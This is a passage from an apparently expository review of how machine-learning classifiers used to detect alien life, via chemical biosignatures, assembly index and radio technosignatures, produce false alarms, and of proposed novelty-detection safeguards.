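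The finding also suggests that, if the forest relies mainly on signals that are present in life and absent elsewhere, it should classify a sample with none of those signals as abiotic. That would fit the result for coal. Such a classifier would more often miss alien life with unfamiliar chemistry than raise a false alarm. A false alarm would require a lifeless sample that shared some of the signals, as the formose product and the Martian meteorite apparently did.

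### The dispute over the empty regions

Each sample can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the known samples occupy only small parts of that space. Cleaves and colleagues suggested that alien life might form a separate cluster in one of the empty regions. Hazen said in a statement quoted by Live Science that the method should be able to detect alien biochemistries as well as life from Earth. He reasons that any life needs molecules that do something useful, so it should produce a selective mixture even if it uses no DNA or amino acids.

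Gupta and Adami draw the opposite conclusion about the same regions. They expect samples from other worlds to fall there, where the classifier's confidence is least meaningful because it has no examples.

Both claims can be true, because they concern different ways of using the data. To find a cluster, a researcher plots the samples and looks for a separate group. A two-category forest can't identify a new group, because it has to divide its votes between "biotic" and "abiotic" using thresholds learned from leaves, fossils, meteorites and laboratory mixtures. Even if alien life formed its own cluster, that wouldn't make the forest's score for it trustworthy.

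In *Detection of Agnostic Molecular Biosignatures in Pyrolysis Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry Data*, Hystad, Cleaves and colleagues (2024) reduced their data to the few combinations of signals that vary most between samples. The samples fell into three groups: abiotic material, living matter, and geologically altered remains such as coal and petroleum. The altered remains were therefore an unfamiliar cluster to a classifier trained only on modern life, much as alien life might be. Cleaves and colleagues would hope to see such a cluster, but the classifier labelled most of the coal and fossil wood abiotic, which is the kind of error Gupta and Adami would fear.

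Geologists already knew, without the plot, that coal came from living things. They would not know the origin of a new cluster of Martian samples, which could come from either an unfamiliar kind of life or an unfamiliar kind of lifeless chemistry. To argue that the cluster came from life, researchers would need to know how much of the plot's empty space lifeless chemistry can fill, and 42 meteorites and 35 laboratory mixtures are too few to establish that.

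## Two other chemical tests: LifeTracer and molecular assembly

In November 2025, Saeedi and colleagues, of Georgia Tech and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, published LifeTracer, a classifier built with only eight lifeless samples. Even 77 may be too few to map abiotic chemistry. The molecular assembly index instead counts the steps needed to build a molecule, and its inventors hold that non-living chemistry can't get past a certain count. LifeTracer learned its pattern from examples, whereas the index rests on a chemical reason that anyone can state and dispute, which might make it less vulnerable to unfamiliar samples.

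### Eight meteorites and ten samples of Earth

Saeedi and colleagues compared eight carbon-rich meteorites with lignite (a soft brown coal), a shale and eight soils, from places such as Antarctica, the Atacama Desert and the grounds of Goddard. They crushed about 200 milligrams of each sample, extracted the organic compounds with a solvent and analyzed them using two-dimensional gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. Their instrument, unlike the Carnegie group's, had a second column, which separates compounds that leave the first one together.

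Software picks out the strong peaks, on average 1,184 per meteorite and 907 per Earth sample. It merges peaks that have the same mass and nearly the same exit times, which leaves 9,152 features, or more than 500 for every sample. For each sample it records only whether a feature is present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0). The classifier is a logistic regression, which here adds up the weights w of the features present, plus a constant b:

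confidence in "biotic" = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)]

Logistic regression gives positive weights to features typical of the Earth samples and negative weights to those typical of meteorites. It was easy to fool in Avida, but its simplicity is useful here because researchers can see which features have the largest weights and try to identify the compounds that produced them.

### What 87% accuracy means with 18 samples

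The researchers tested the model by cross-validation, holding out two samples at a time. They ran ten rounds, reshuffling the samples into pairs each time. The average accuracy was just over 87%.

Each mistake among 18 samples lowers the score by 5.6 percentage points, so LifeTracer's average amounts to a little over two mistakes per round. A model that always answered "Earth" would score 56%. The ten shuffles reuse the same 18 samples, so they don't add evidence about new samples. For 16 correct out of 18, or 89%, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 99%.

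Only the eight meteorites can produce false positives, so one misclassified meteorite would mean a false positive rate of 12.5%. If the true rate were 31%, LifeTracer would still classify all eight correctly about one time in 20. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose logistic regression after it did best of four methods on these samples, and they tuned the peak-finding software on six compounds in the same eight meteorites.

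The main text of the paper doesn't name the misclassified samples, but the evidence on individual compounds suggests two candidates. These are the compounds with the most influence in each direction:

| Compound | Counts towards | Detected in |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | Abiotic | All the meteorites except EET 96029 |
| Possibly a methyl biphenyl | Abiotic | All the meteorites except EET 96029 |
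| A benzene ring with six extra carbon atoms | Biotic | Six Earth samples and the meteorite ALH 83100 |
| Possibly 9-methyldecalin | Biotic | Four Earth samples |

The meteorite EET 96029 lacks both of the leading signs of a meteorite, and another meteorite, ALH 83100, has the leading sign of life. If LifeTracer misclassified either one, that was a false positive. Neither error is certain, because the classification also depends on many features with smaller weights.

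Of the 140 groups of features that at least two samples shared, 69 were artefacts or contamination from the instrument. Saeedi and colleagues set the weights of these to zero and found that accuracy didn't change. But when they checked the raw data, they found that 17 of the 31 compounds they had identified were also present in samples that the software had marked as lacking them, usually in smaller amounts. A compound marked as absent may therefore have been present below the cut-off, and a richer sample of the same material could get a different score.

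### Whether LifeTracer learned "abiotic" or only "meteorite"

All of LifeTracer's abiotic samples fell from space and all its biotic samples came from Earth. Renaming the two categories "space" and "Earth" would not change any of the model's weights or scores. Saeedi and colleagues tested the hypothesis that meteorites can be distinguished from terrestrial samples, and their results support it, but it is an assumption that LifeTracer can also distinguish abiotic from biotic chemistry.

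Naphthalene illustrates the problem. It is the simplest of the polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), flat molecules made of joined carbon rings. PAHs in meteorites form through reactions in cold space, while on Earth they form when coal and oil burn. The presence of naphthalene thus reflects how and where it formed, and a lifeless planet without much meteorite dust might have little of it. The compounds from meteorites also tended to evaporate more easily. The researchers attribute this to abiotic chemistry, but exposed soil would lose its most volatile compounds to the air regardless of how they formed.

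The best evidence that LifeTracer detected more than handling or contamination comes from Murchison, Australia, where one of the meteorites landed in 1969. Soil collected from the landing site contains both of the leading biotic compounds, but the meteorite lacks the stronger one. The label for the Aguas Zarcas meteorite is less certain. LifeTracer counts it as simply abiotic, but Yoffe and colleagues list two of its fragments as a mixture of abiotic material and biological contamination, even though people collected them before rain fell on the site. This doubt matters because LifeTracer has only eight abiotic samples.

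A proper test would use lifeless material that isn't a meteorite. Guttenberg, Chen and colleagues (2021) included such material in *Classification of the Biogenicity of Complex Organic Mixtures*. They trained a logistic regression to sort 56 mass spectra of microbes, petroleum, three meteorites and various laboratory-made mixtures into four categories, with up to 92% accuracy. When they plotted the two combinations of signals that varied most, the meteorites lay close to the fresh microbes, and the laboratory mixtures lay closer to petroleum. The classifier could still separate them using further combinations, but its training data included both kinds of lifeless material. A model whose only lifeless training examples were meteorites would have had no basis for grouping the laboratory mixtures with them.

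Guttenberg and colleagues also generated artificial spectra that blended features of their categories, and wrote that these might help someone trying to "fool" new classifiers. Five years later, Gupta and Adami proposed attacking a classifier of chemical data.

The haze of Saturn's moon Titan would also be hard to classify. *Quantifying Building Blocks of Life in Planetary Analog Materials* (2026) reports that a laboratory imitation of the haze contained ten amino acids, elevated amounts of nucleobases (components of DNA and RNA) and an unexpectedly broad range of long-chain fatty acids. Saeedi and colleagues describe long carbon chains as typical of life and short, branched ones as typical of meteorites, so Titan's haze would break that pattern without any life. LifeTracer might still classify it correctly, but partly by luck, because a compound that appeared in none of the 18 samples has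 no weight and doesn't affect the score. If a sample contained none of the 9,152 known features, the constant b alone would determine the result.

### Counting the steps to build a molecule

*Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) defines a molecule's assembly index as the smallest number of joins needed to build it from the bonds between its atoms, ignoring hydrogen. Any piece built along the way can be reused without repeating the joins that made it. This definition doesn't require a collection of living and lifeless samples.

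Nonane is a straight chain of nine carbon atoms held together by eight identical bonds. Joining two bonds makes a two-bond piece, joining two of those makes a four-bond piece, and joining two of those makes the full chain, for a total of three joins. Glycine, the simplest amino acid, has only four bonds, but they are all different: nitrogen to carbon, carbon to carbon, and two kinds of carbon to oxygen. No piece can be reused, so glycine also takes three joins. The 2021 method counts making the first bond as a step too, so it gives 4 for both molecules.

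The index therefore rises with variety more than with size. This helps avoid false positives from PAHs, which are common in space and highly repetitive. Benzo[j]fluoranthene, a PAH found in meteorites, has an index of 6, but it has the same Bertz score, an older measure of complexity, as molecules whose index is typically about 15.

To explain why an index of 15 matters, Marshall and colleagues modelled the building of a molecule as a series of random choices. Each join makes more joins possible, so the chance of following one particular path falls faster with each step. They allowed some choices to be up to 10,000 times as likely as others, since real reactions differ greatly in speed, and generated three million sets of possible paths. Even the most likely path to a molecule with an index between 15 and 20 had a chance of about one in 10²³, which is roughly one molecule in a mole, the chemist's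 standard quantity. No instrument could detect a single molecule. If an instrument finds thousands of identical copies of such a molecule, something other than chance must have favoured its formation.

They then measured real samples with tandem mass spectrometry, which isolates one kind of molecule, breaks it apart and records the fragments. Among more than 100 known molecules, those with a higher index broke into more kinds of fragment, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers could therefore use the number of fragments to estimate the index of a molecule whose structure was unknown. For each mixture, they used the highest value. Only samples from living things, such as bacteria, yeast and beer, exceeded about 15. Laboratory mixtures, rocks and the Murchison meteorite did not. Bay sediment and some of the Scotch whisky also did not, and these were false negatives.

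The researchers argue that the index is robust against false positives because it is the minimum number of steps needed to build a molecule, and real chemistry rarely takes a shorter route. This argument doesn't cover measurement errors. If the instrument breaks up two molecules of the same mass at once, their fragments are counted together and the result looks more complex than either molecule. Marshall and colleagues took steps against this and don't believe it affected their results. The risk would be greater in an unfamiliar mixture, and a single meteorite can contain tens of thousands of organic compounds.

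The gap between abiotic molecules and the threshold may also be small. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) puts the highest known assembly index for an abiotically made molecule at about 14, for the amino acid tryptophan. But Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, give tryptophan a value of 12 by the 2021 method and 11 by a later, exact one. They also note that the threshold of 15 came from the 2021 method, so it should probably be 13 or 14 on the exact scale.

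### The 2026 machine-learning version

Many planned missions will carry simpler mass spectrometers that can't isolate a molecule and break it apart in stages. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from the simpler data, using XGBoost (called XGB in the Avida study). They took their training and test data from a public collection of spectra of 32,603 known molecules, whose indices they could calculate from the molecules' structures.

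To measure error, they divided the difference between each estimate and the true index by the true index, squared the result, and averaged the squares. The best simple formula had an error of 0.12, and XGBoost had an error of 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so a typical XGBoost estimate was off by about 20%, or three steps for a molecule with an index of 15. On molecules from a second collection, the error was 0.07, which corresponds to about 26%, or four steps for an index of 15.

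An error of three or four steps is large when the result depends on whether a molecule's index is above 15. The model tended to overestimate low indices and underestimate high ones. Rutter and colleagues call this conservative, because it makes the model unlikely to overestimate the index of a molecule that is already complex. But a false positive would come from a molecule below the threshold. A molecule with a true index of 12 would have to be overestimated by more than 25% to cross it, which is not far outside the typical error. If a mission measured hundreds of compounds and took the highest estimate, as the 2021 study did, it would select for overestimates, much as ranking samples by a classifier's score selects for its mistakes.

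The overestimates are less worrying because they have a recognisable cause. They were more common among heavy molecules that break into unusually many fragments, such as long hydrocarbon chains. These have low indices to begin with. Dodecane, the largest organic molecule yet found on Mars, takes five joins to build, so the model would have to overestimate its index threefold to reach 15.

Instrument settings had a larger effect. In simulated spectra, a model trained at one collision energy had nearly twice the error when tested at another, 0.060 instead of 0.031. The Carnegie group would face the same difficulty in moving its classifier to a rover. The study tested single molecules with known structures, not living and lifeless samples, so it gives no false-positive rate for detecting life.

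### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the Carnegie classifier, looked for abiotic counterexamples among minerals. Some minerals contain clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms that probably assemble in water before the crystal grows around them. The researchers treated these clusters as molecules and counted the steps:

| Mineral containing the cluster | Index, 2021 method | Index, exact method |
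|---|---|---|
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

They conclude that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life. They also suggest that complex organic crystals might build up on Titan over billions of years, though the candidates they list have indices of only 5 to 10.

Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) reply in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They argue that mineral clusters, which are made of different building blocks, should have their own threshold, and that in solution these clusters pair with other ions in so many ways that nobody could count identical copies. They also object that Hazen and colleagues calculated the indices without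 measuring them.

In *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices'* (2024), Hazen's team answers that the bonds in question are mostly covalent, that chemists have studied similar clusters in solution, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies. The team says its calculations followed the assembly theorists' published instructions. It also argues that if the theory covers only organic molecules, it can't be the sole basis for an agnostic biosignature.

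The minerals refute the 2021 paper's broad claim that all molecules with a high index come from life or technology, but the refutation is less clear if life helped form them. Vanarsite, paddlewheelite and ewingite form where oxygen is plentiful, and on Earth photosynthesis supplied it. Hazen and colleagues first presented ilmajokite as free of biological influence, but later accepted in a reply that their earlier work had described it, too, as biologically mediated. They argue that microbes didn't assemble the clusters and that a lifeless planet could also have oxygen. That seems right, since oxygen alone doesn't select one structure out of trillions.

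The mineral results do not refute the narrower claim about organic molecules, which is the one that matters for most missions. A gas chromatograph handles only what will evaporate, so a cluster of uranium and carbonate would be unlikely to reach the detector. However, the narrower claim has less theory behind it. The random-choice model seemed universal because it used no details of particular bonds. If minerals can exceed an assembly index of 15 because their chemistry favours certain structures, some unfamiliar organic chemistry might do the same.

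### A stated rule against a learned pattern

The assembly index has a clear advantage over LifeTracer with molecules that nobody has seen before, because its definition applies to any molecule, whereas LifeTracer has no weight for new ones. But its threshold of 15 depends on the samples tested, much as a classifier's boundary depends on its training examples. The number comes from a short list of abiotic samples that happened to fall below it, and Walker and colleagues accept that more data might shift it. Theory doesn't fix the threshold either. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) estimates that it grows with the amount of material, from about 20 for a mole of molecules to about 44 for a planet's worth, and that it may be lower in practice.

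A spectrometer on another world would produce spectra, which a machine-learning model trained on known molecules would have to convert into assembly indices. An unfamiliar molecule could mislead that model, as it could any other classifier, and researchers could calculate the index from its definition only after working out the molecule's structure.

The stated rule is still less exposed, mainly because people can deliberately look for its failures. A single organic molecule above the threshold, made in quantity without life, would refute it, and *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* proposes a contest to make one from simple ingredients in a single pot. Researchers could also test the machine-learning step, because the index of a known molecule can be calculated. They could run a fooling search through a database of real compounds, pick out those that the model rates above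 15, and check how many actually are. Avida also allowed researchers to check a model's output against known answers. They can find out how LifeTracer handles an unfamiliar lifeless material only by obtaining some and measuring it.

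## False alarms in an AI search for radio signals

When radio astronomers search for aliens, human transmitters fill their recordings with signals much like the one they hope to find.

A technosignature is a sign of technology beyond Earth, such as a laser or a giant structure around a star. Most searches have looked for a narrowband radio signal, which concentrates its power in a few hertz of the spectrum. Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* that no known natural source in space makes signals that narrow, so natural look-alikes are less of a worry than they are for biosignatures. But satellites, aircraft and electronic devices make narrow signals all the time, which astronomers call radio frequency interference. In these searches, a false positive is interference that a detector classifies as alien.

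### On the star and off it

Breakthrough Listen, the largest programme of this kind, distinguishes signals from interference by moving the telescope. *The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026) explains that the telescope points at a star for five minutes, then at another part of the sky for five minutes, and repeats this twice. A signal from the star should appear in the three on-target scans but not in the three off-target ones. Interference leaks in from the side wherever the telescope points, so it should appear in all six.

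A second clue is that an alien signal should drift in frequency, because the Earth and the alien planet both rotate and orbit. A siren changes pitch as it passes for a similar reason. On a plot with frequency across and time down, a drifting signal is a slanted line, while a stationary transmitter near the telescope makes a vertical one.

Some interference passes both tests. Its frequency may drift because the transmitter's electronics are unstable, or it may happen to fade whenever the telescope turns away. The largest searches pick up hundreds of millions of signals, so even rare coincidences occur many times. Croft compares the signals that remain to a piece of gravel stuck in the tread of a shoe, which differs from the rest of the gravel on the path only because it fit the gap.

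### A detector without the off-target scans

In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, independent researcher Imran (2026) measured which signals one AI detector misclassifies. The detector is a convolutional network built to a public design from a competition that Breakthrough Listen ran in 2021. The organisers released recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, some with simulated alien signals added, and invited anyone to build a detector.

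Each recording consists of six images, one per scan, with 273 time steps and 256 frequency channels. Imran's network takes in only the three on-target images, joined end to end. Software discards the other three beforehand.

Imran counted any score above 0.1309 as a detection, because 99% of the signal-free recordings held out of training scored below that. At this threshold the network found 663 of 1,200 simulated signals of the familiar kind, or 55%. Imran then froze the network and added new signals to 300 real recordings, using ten shapes at five levels of brightness, for a total of 15,000 tests. The five shapes that represented alien transmissions went into the on-target scans only, while the five that represented interference went into all six scans.

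The table gives the share of tests that the network counted as detections. Brightness is in multiples of the typical noise.

| Added signal | Meant to be | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line drifting 60 channels | Alien | 18% | 41% | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| Curved line | Alien | 45% | 53% | 34% | 13% | 2% |
| S-shaped line | Alien | 25% | 57% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Pulsed line | Alien | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
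| Burst that sweeps across frequencies | Alien | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Straight line drifting 45 channels | Interference | 46% | 63% | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| Four other kinds of interference | Interference | 1% | 1–2% | 0–1% | 1% | 1% |

One kind of interference caused nearly all the false alarms. At the brightness that caused the most false alarms, the network flagged this interference more often than the alien line most like it. Both are slanted straight lines, but they differ in whether they continue in the off-target scans. The network never receives those scans, so it could separate the lines only by slope. The deciding evidence was missing from the input, and more training on the same three images could not supply it. By contrast, in the failure Gupta and Adami found, every Avida program contained the evidence their network needed.

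The network did reject vertical lines, combs of parallel lines and two other kinds of interference. Imran argues that it rejected them because of how they looked, since it had no information about where they came from.

These false alarms also had lower confidence scores than the ones in Avida. At the worst brightness, the twelve highest-scoring examples averaged 0.71. But the twelve best detections of the curved alien line averaged 0.70, so a stricter threshold would have removed true detections along with the false alarms.

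The missed signals have other causes. The network almost never flagged pulses or sweeping bursts, which may have been unlike anything in its training set. It also missed most of the bright lines, including those of the kind it was trained on. For that kind, detections fell from 59% to 9% as brightness rose from 0.5 to 4. Imran offers two untested explanations. The competition's organisers rescaled each recording after adding a signal, and Imran did not, so the bright test signals may have differed from those in the training data. Alternatively, the interference in the training data may have been brighter than the simulated signals, which would make the network less likely to flag bright signals.

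Either way, the network would have learned something about how people made the training data. Croft recalls that this also happened in the competition, where the winning entry exploited subtleties in how the organisers had added the signals. Astronomers have few real examples to train on, apart from transmissions from spacecraft such as Voyager.

The 63% rate is for one shape of artificial interference, which Imran chose because it resembled the training signals. It is not a rate for real interference in general, and it comes from a single network trained once.

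### A filter that removed the real signals too

Imran tried to restore the missing comparison without retraining. For each detection, a filter averaged each frequency channel over time, subtracted the off-target average from the on-target one, and smoothed the result. It kept the detection only if the largest remaining difference exceeded 1.03, since 99% of the unaltered recordings fell below that level. Before running the filter, Imran decided it would count as a success only if false alarms fell and the share of alien signals detected dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

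With the filter, false alarms from the slanted interference fell from 63% to under 1% at the worst brightness. Across all the tests, however, the filter kept only 25 of 1,775 correct detections (1.4%) and 6 of 502 false ones (1.2%). Reporting only the fall in false alarms could have made the filter look very successful.

The arithmetic explains the failure. A drifting line spends only a little time in each channel, so averaging over time spreads it thin. In Imran's tests, a line that drifted across D channels kept about this fraction of its brightness in each one:

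1.2 × √(2π) ÷ D ≈ 3 ÷ D

For a drift of 60 channels, that is 0.05. Even the brightest line, at four times the noise, would add only about 0.2 to the average, far below the 1.03 it needed. In the unaltered recordings, on-target and off-target scans already typically differed by 0.185. Imran suggests comparing the scans along the path of the line, or training a detector on all six scans, but tested neither.

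### The 2023 search of 820 stars

An earlier search had used all six scans. In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) applied AI to 480 hours of Green Bank recordings. One network reduced each scan to eight numbers. They trained it on simulated alien signals to make these numbers similar among the on-target scans but different between on-target and off-target scans, and on simulated interference to make them similar across all six scans. A random forest of 1,000 trees then classified the results.

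In a test on 24,000 simulated examples, half of them without an alien signal, the system found 98.5% of the signals, and 99.3% of the examples it flagged contained one. It therefore wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the examples without a signal.

The system raised 2,917,789 alarms on the real recordings, which were cut into about 115 million overlapping windows. That is 2.5% of the windows, more than three times the rate in the test. Ma and colleagues suspect that the system overfitted to its training backgrounds, which came from only three sets of observations, and that it learned artefacts left by adding simulated signals.

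The higher error rate contributed less to the problem than the amount of data searched. Even at an error rate of 0.7%, the search would have raised about 800,000 alarms, and perhaps none of them would have been an alien signal.

Ma and colleagues discarded the most crowded frequencies and kept only alarms with more than 90% confidence, which left 20,515. They inspected these by eye and found eight promising signals, from five stars. Most of the others looked like interference. This is stronger evidence for Adami's worry than anything in the chemical studies, because the system made thousands of high-confidence errors on ordinary observations. The errors were still rare, at about one in 5,600 windows. The random forest, which was hardest to fool in Avida, didn't prevent them, perhaps because it could use only the eight numbers per scan that the network passed on.

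In May 2022 the team pointed the Green Bank Telescope at the five stars again. The same software raised 72 alarms, none of which resembled the original eight. Those eight dated from 2016, and a transmitter could have stopped or turned away since then, so the new observations don't prove that they were interference.

A later search without AI makes interference a more likely explanation for the eight signals from 2023. In *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024) used a simple statistic to pick out stretches of spectrum with a signal only in the on-target scans. They found 14,168 stretches, including five of the eight signals, and attributed everything they found to probable interference, often because a signal with nearly the same frequency and drift had appeared in observations of a different star.

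### Ranking candidates and giving a verdict

The system was useful even though 20,507 of its 20,515 alarms were rejected and the other eight were unconfirmed, because it reduced 115 million windows to a number that people could inspect. Ma and colleagues turned the 20,515 plots into a video at four frames per second, which would run for about 85 minutes, so a first look at each false alarm takes a quarter of a second.

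*Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations* (Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues, 2025) describes software designed solely to rank candidates. A first filter cut about 100 billion sets of scans to a million. The software then ranked those by how quiet their part of the spectrum was and by how closely the on-target scans resembled each other. Among the top-ranked candidates, 22% looked good enough for a second inspection, compared with less than 3% of those picked at random. The ranking therefore helped the researchers decide where to look first, but all of the roughly 20,000 candidates they inspected were false alarms.

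Pardo and colleagues contrast searching for radio signals with scanning luggage at an airport. The scanner must not miss a weapon, so security staff accept as many false alarms as that takes. In a radio search, people can accept only as many false alarms as they have time to examine.

Because of that limit, nobody examines a candidate that ranks too low. None of the eight signals from 2023 reached the people checking this search. The first filter removed two, three were in observations that the researchers had discarded as too noisy, and the other three ranked near the top but not high enough. The recordings were still in the archive, so researchers could still examine all eight.

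On a space mission, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the classifier's scores are used. If a rover uses them to choose which rock to examine next, a false alarm wastes some time and power. But if the score is the main evidence that reaches Earth, a false alarm becomes a false discovery unless human reviewers catch it.

### When the signal does not come back

Newer telescopes can't always archive their recordings. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a search on a South African array that still uses a conventional program to find drifting signals, though the team expects to add more sophisticated methods. According to Croft, a detection there triggers the system to save the raw data for later analysis. False alarms therefore take up storage, but real-time systems like this one discard the data their software rejects, so a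 missed signal can't be recovered.

A false alarm is also harder to identify if the signal never returns. In April 2019 the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a narrow, drifting signal while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal, blc1, lasted about five hours and was absent from the off-target scans. A conventional program, not AI, found it. Sheikh and colleagues looked for it again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021, and found nothing.

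The researchers searched the rest of the spectrum recorded that day and found 63 signals with the same pattern of drift or its mirror image. Unlike blc1, these appeared in off-target scans. The gaps in frequency between blc1 and three of these signals were multiples of about 2 megahertz, a common clock frequency in electronic devices. Blc1 came from human electronics, and its strength had happened to vary in step with the telescope's movements.

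Ma, Croft and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Neural Network Based Reverse Radio Spectrogram Search Algorithm*, later used a neural network to automatically retrieve archived signals that resemble a new one, which helps to expose false alarms. Checking the raw data can also expose them. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) reports three candidates that passed every filter, but the researchers traced them to probable interference after reprocessing the original recordings in finer detail.

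If the Parkes system had saved only a narrow band of frequencies around blc1, scientists would have lost the look-alike signals and might still be unable to explain it. A chemical probe faces a similar risk. Pyrolysis destroys the speck of rock being measured, and the next speck may have a different composition. If the probe sent back only a classifier's score, scientists would have no spectrum to check for other explanations.

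## Proposed safeguards against false detections

The Avida network had to label every string a replicator or a non-replicator, however odd the string was. In *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, Scharf agrees that Gupta and Adami have found a critical challenge, but suggests letting algorithms "notice situations where things look askew" and answer "unknown". In the fruit example, such a program would ideally answer "unknown" for both the banana and the glass bauble.

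The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to when it should give no verdict, since that confidence was practically 100% for the strings that fooled the network. The program needs a separate score for how much an input differs from the training examples, and it should give no verdict when that score exceeds a threshold.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

One way to get this score is to measure distance. The program stores its training examples and compares each new input with them:

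novelty = distance from the input to the nearest training example

With photographs, the program usually compares features that a neural network has extracted, because two pictures of the same rock can differ in almost every pixel.

The other way is to try to rebuild the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. If it has practised only on familiar examples, it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly:

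novelty = difference between the input and its reconstruction

Scharf writes in his 2026 paper that one kind of autoencoder seems very effective at finding unusual minerals in images from Mars rovers.

*VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested distance-based methods on Curiosity rover images. The programs were trained on 9,302 small images of typical Martian ground, then had to pick out images that experts had marked as novel, such as those of meteorites, mineral veins and drill holes. The score was the chance that a program would rate a random novel image as more unusual than a random typical one, so guessing would score 0.5. PatchCore, which looks for the nearest stored example, scored 0.81. The best autoencoder in an earlier study of the same images scored 0.705. Genilotti and colleagues explain that autoencoders can become so good at reconstruction that they also rebuild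 things absent from their training data.

PatchCore performed less well when only 5% of the test images were novel, which is closer to what a rover would encounter. Its precision, averaged over all thresholds, was then 16%. It also depended on training data free of novel images. When the researchers made 5% of the training images novel, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.40, because similar novel images in the test set now closely matched stored examples. The score of a method that stores averages instead of individual examples fell only from 0.73 to 0.71.

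Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories, and these may not separate the categories from anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based method could flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

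Another proposed safeguard is to add an "unseen" category with its own training examples. In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" things. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the "unseen" category, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Retraining image classifiers on pictures that had fooled them produced similarly mixed results.

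*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tests networks trained on ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set so that they accept 95% of familiar images. The table gives the paper's figures for the share of unfamiliar images they also accept. The simplest method rejects an image if the classifier's confidence is low, and the improved one adds a second signal.

| Network | Similar to familiar images, confidence only | Similar, with added signal | Very different images, confidence only | Very different, with added signal |
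|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 69% | 52% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| Swin-T | 71% | 64% | 49% | 43% |

Even the better method rejected only about a third of the unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones. This is still worthwhile, as long as nobody takes acceptance as proof that a sample is familiar.

A stricter threshold would reject more samples, leaving more without an answer. *Biologically Informed Representation Learning for Robust Cross-Center Generalization of MALDI-TOF Mass Spectrometry* (2026) describes software that rejects clinical spectra far from its training data, and reports both the software's accuracy on the rest and the share it accepted. A life detector needs both figures too, because one that is 99% accurate on the samples it classifies but answers "unknown" for nine in ten would be of little use to a probe that collects only a few.

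An "unknown" option does not prevent false positives from lifeless material that produces a familiar signal. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* treats such material as the main threat to a convincing detection.

### A distance rule for Avida

Avida can be used to estimate the gains and losses from a distance rule. Gupta and Adami did not test such a rule, so the estimate below is a calculation from published figures.

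One possible safeguard is to let the program answer "replicator" only if a string is within two changes of a replicator in the training set, and "unknown" otherwise. Gupta and Adami found that most of their fooling strings were three or four changes from the nearest replicator of any kind, so this rule would reject most of them, regardless of the network's confidence.

It would also keep most true replicators outside the training set. More than 90% of replicators belong to one large cluster, where each is a single change away from at least one other replicator. Since 80% of replicators were in the training set, a new one with only one such neighbour has about an 80% chance of passing. With five neighbours, the chance that none was in the training set is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Replicators two changes away further increase the chance of passing.

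The number of strings within two changes of one replicator is:

1 + (9 × 25) + (36 × 25²) = 22,726

For the 28,936 replicators in the training set, the rule would allow at most 658 million strings, or 0.012% of the total. The network probably accepts about 3 billion non-replicators, so the rule would remove at least three-quarters of these false positives.

The false positives that remained would be hard to remove. Most single changes to a replicator are fatal, so the region the rule accepts is full of strings that closely resemble replicators but don't replicate. The network's training set probably included only about four non-replicators that close to a replicator. Although the rule defeats the search that Gupta and Adami ran, a new search for fooling strings that stayed within two changes of a known replicator would therefore probably succeed.

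The rule would also miss some real replicators. C G and Adami found some with no other replicator within four changes, and the rule would reject any of these that weren't in the training set. It would miss more if a whole type were missing from training. Among replicators of eight instructions, C G and colleagues found two types, fg and hc, that never share a cluster. Turning an fg replicator into an hc one requires introducing the letters c, h and r, which usually takes at least three changes. A researcher who knew only the fg type would get "unknown" for most of the others, although they copy themselves just as well.

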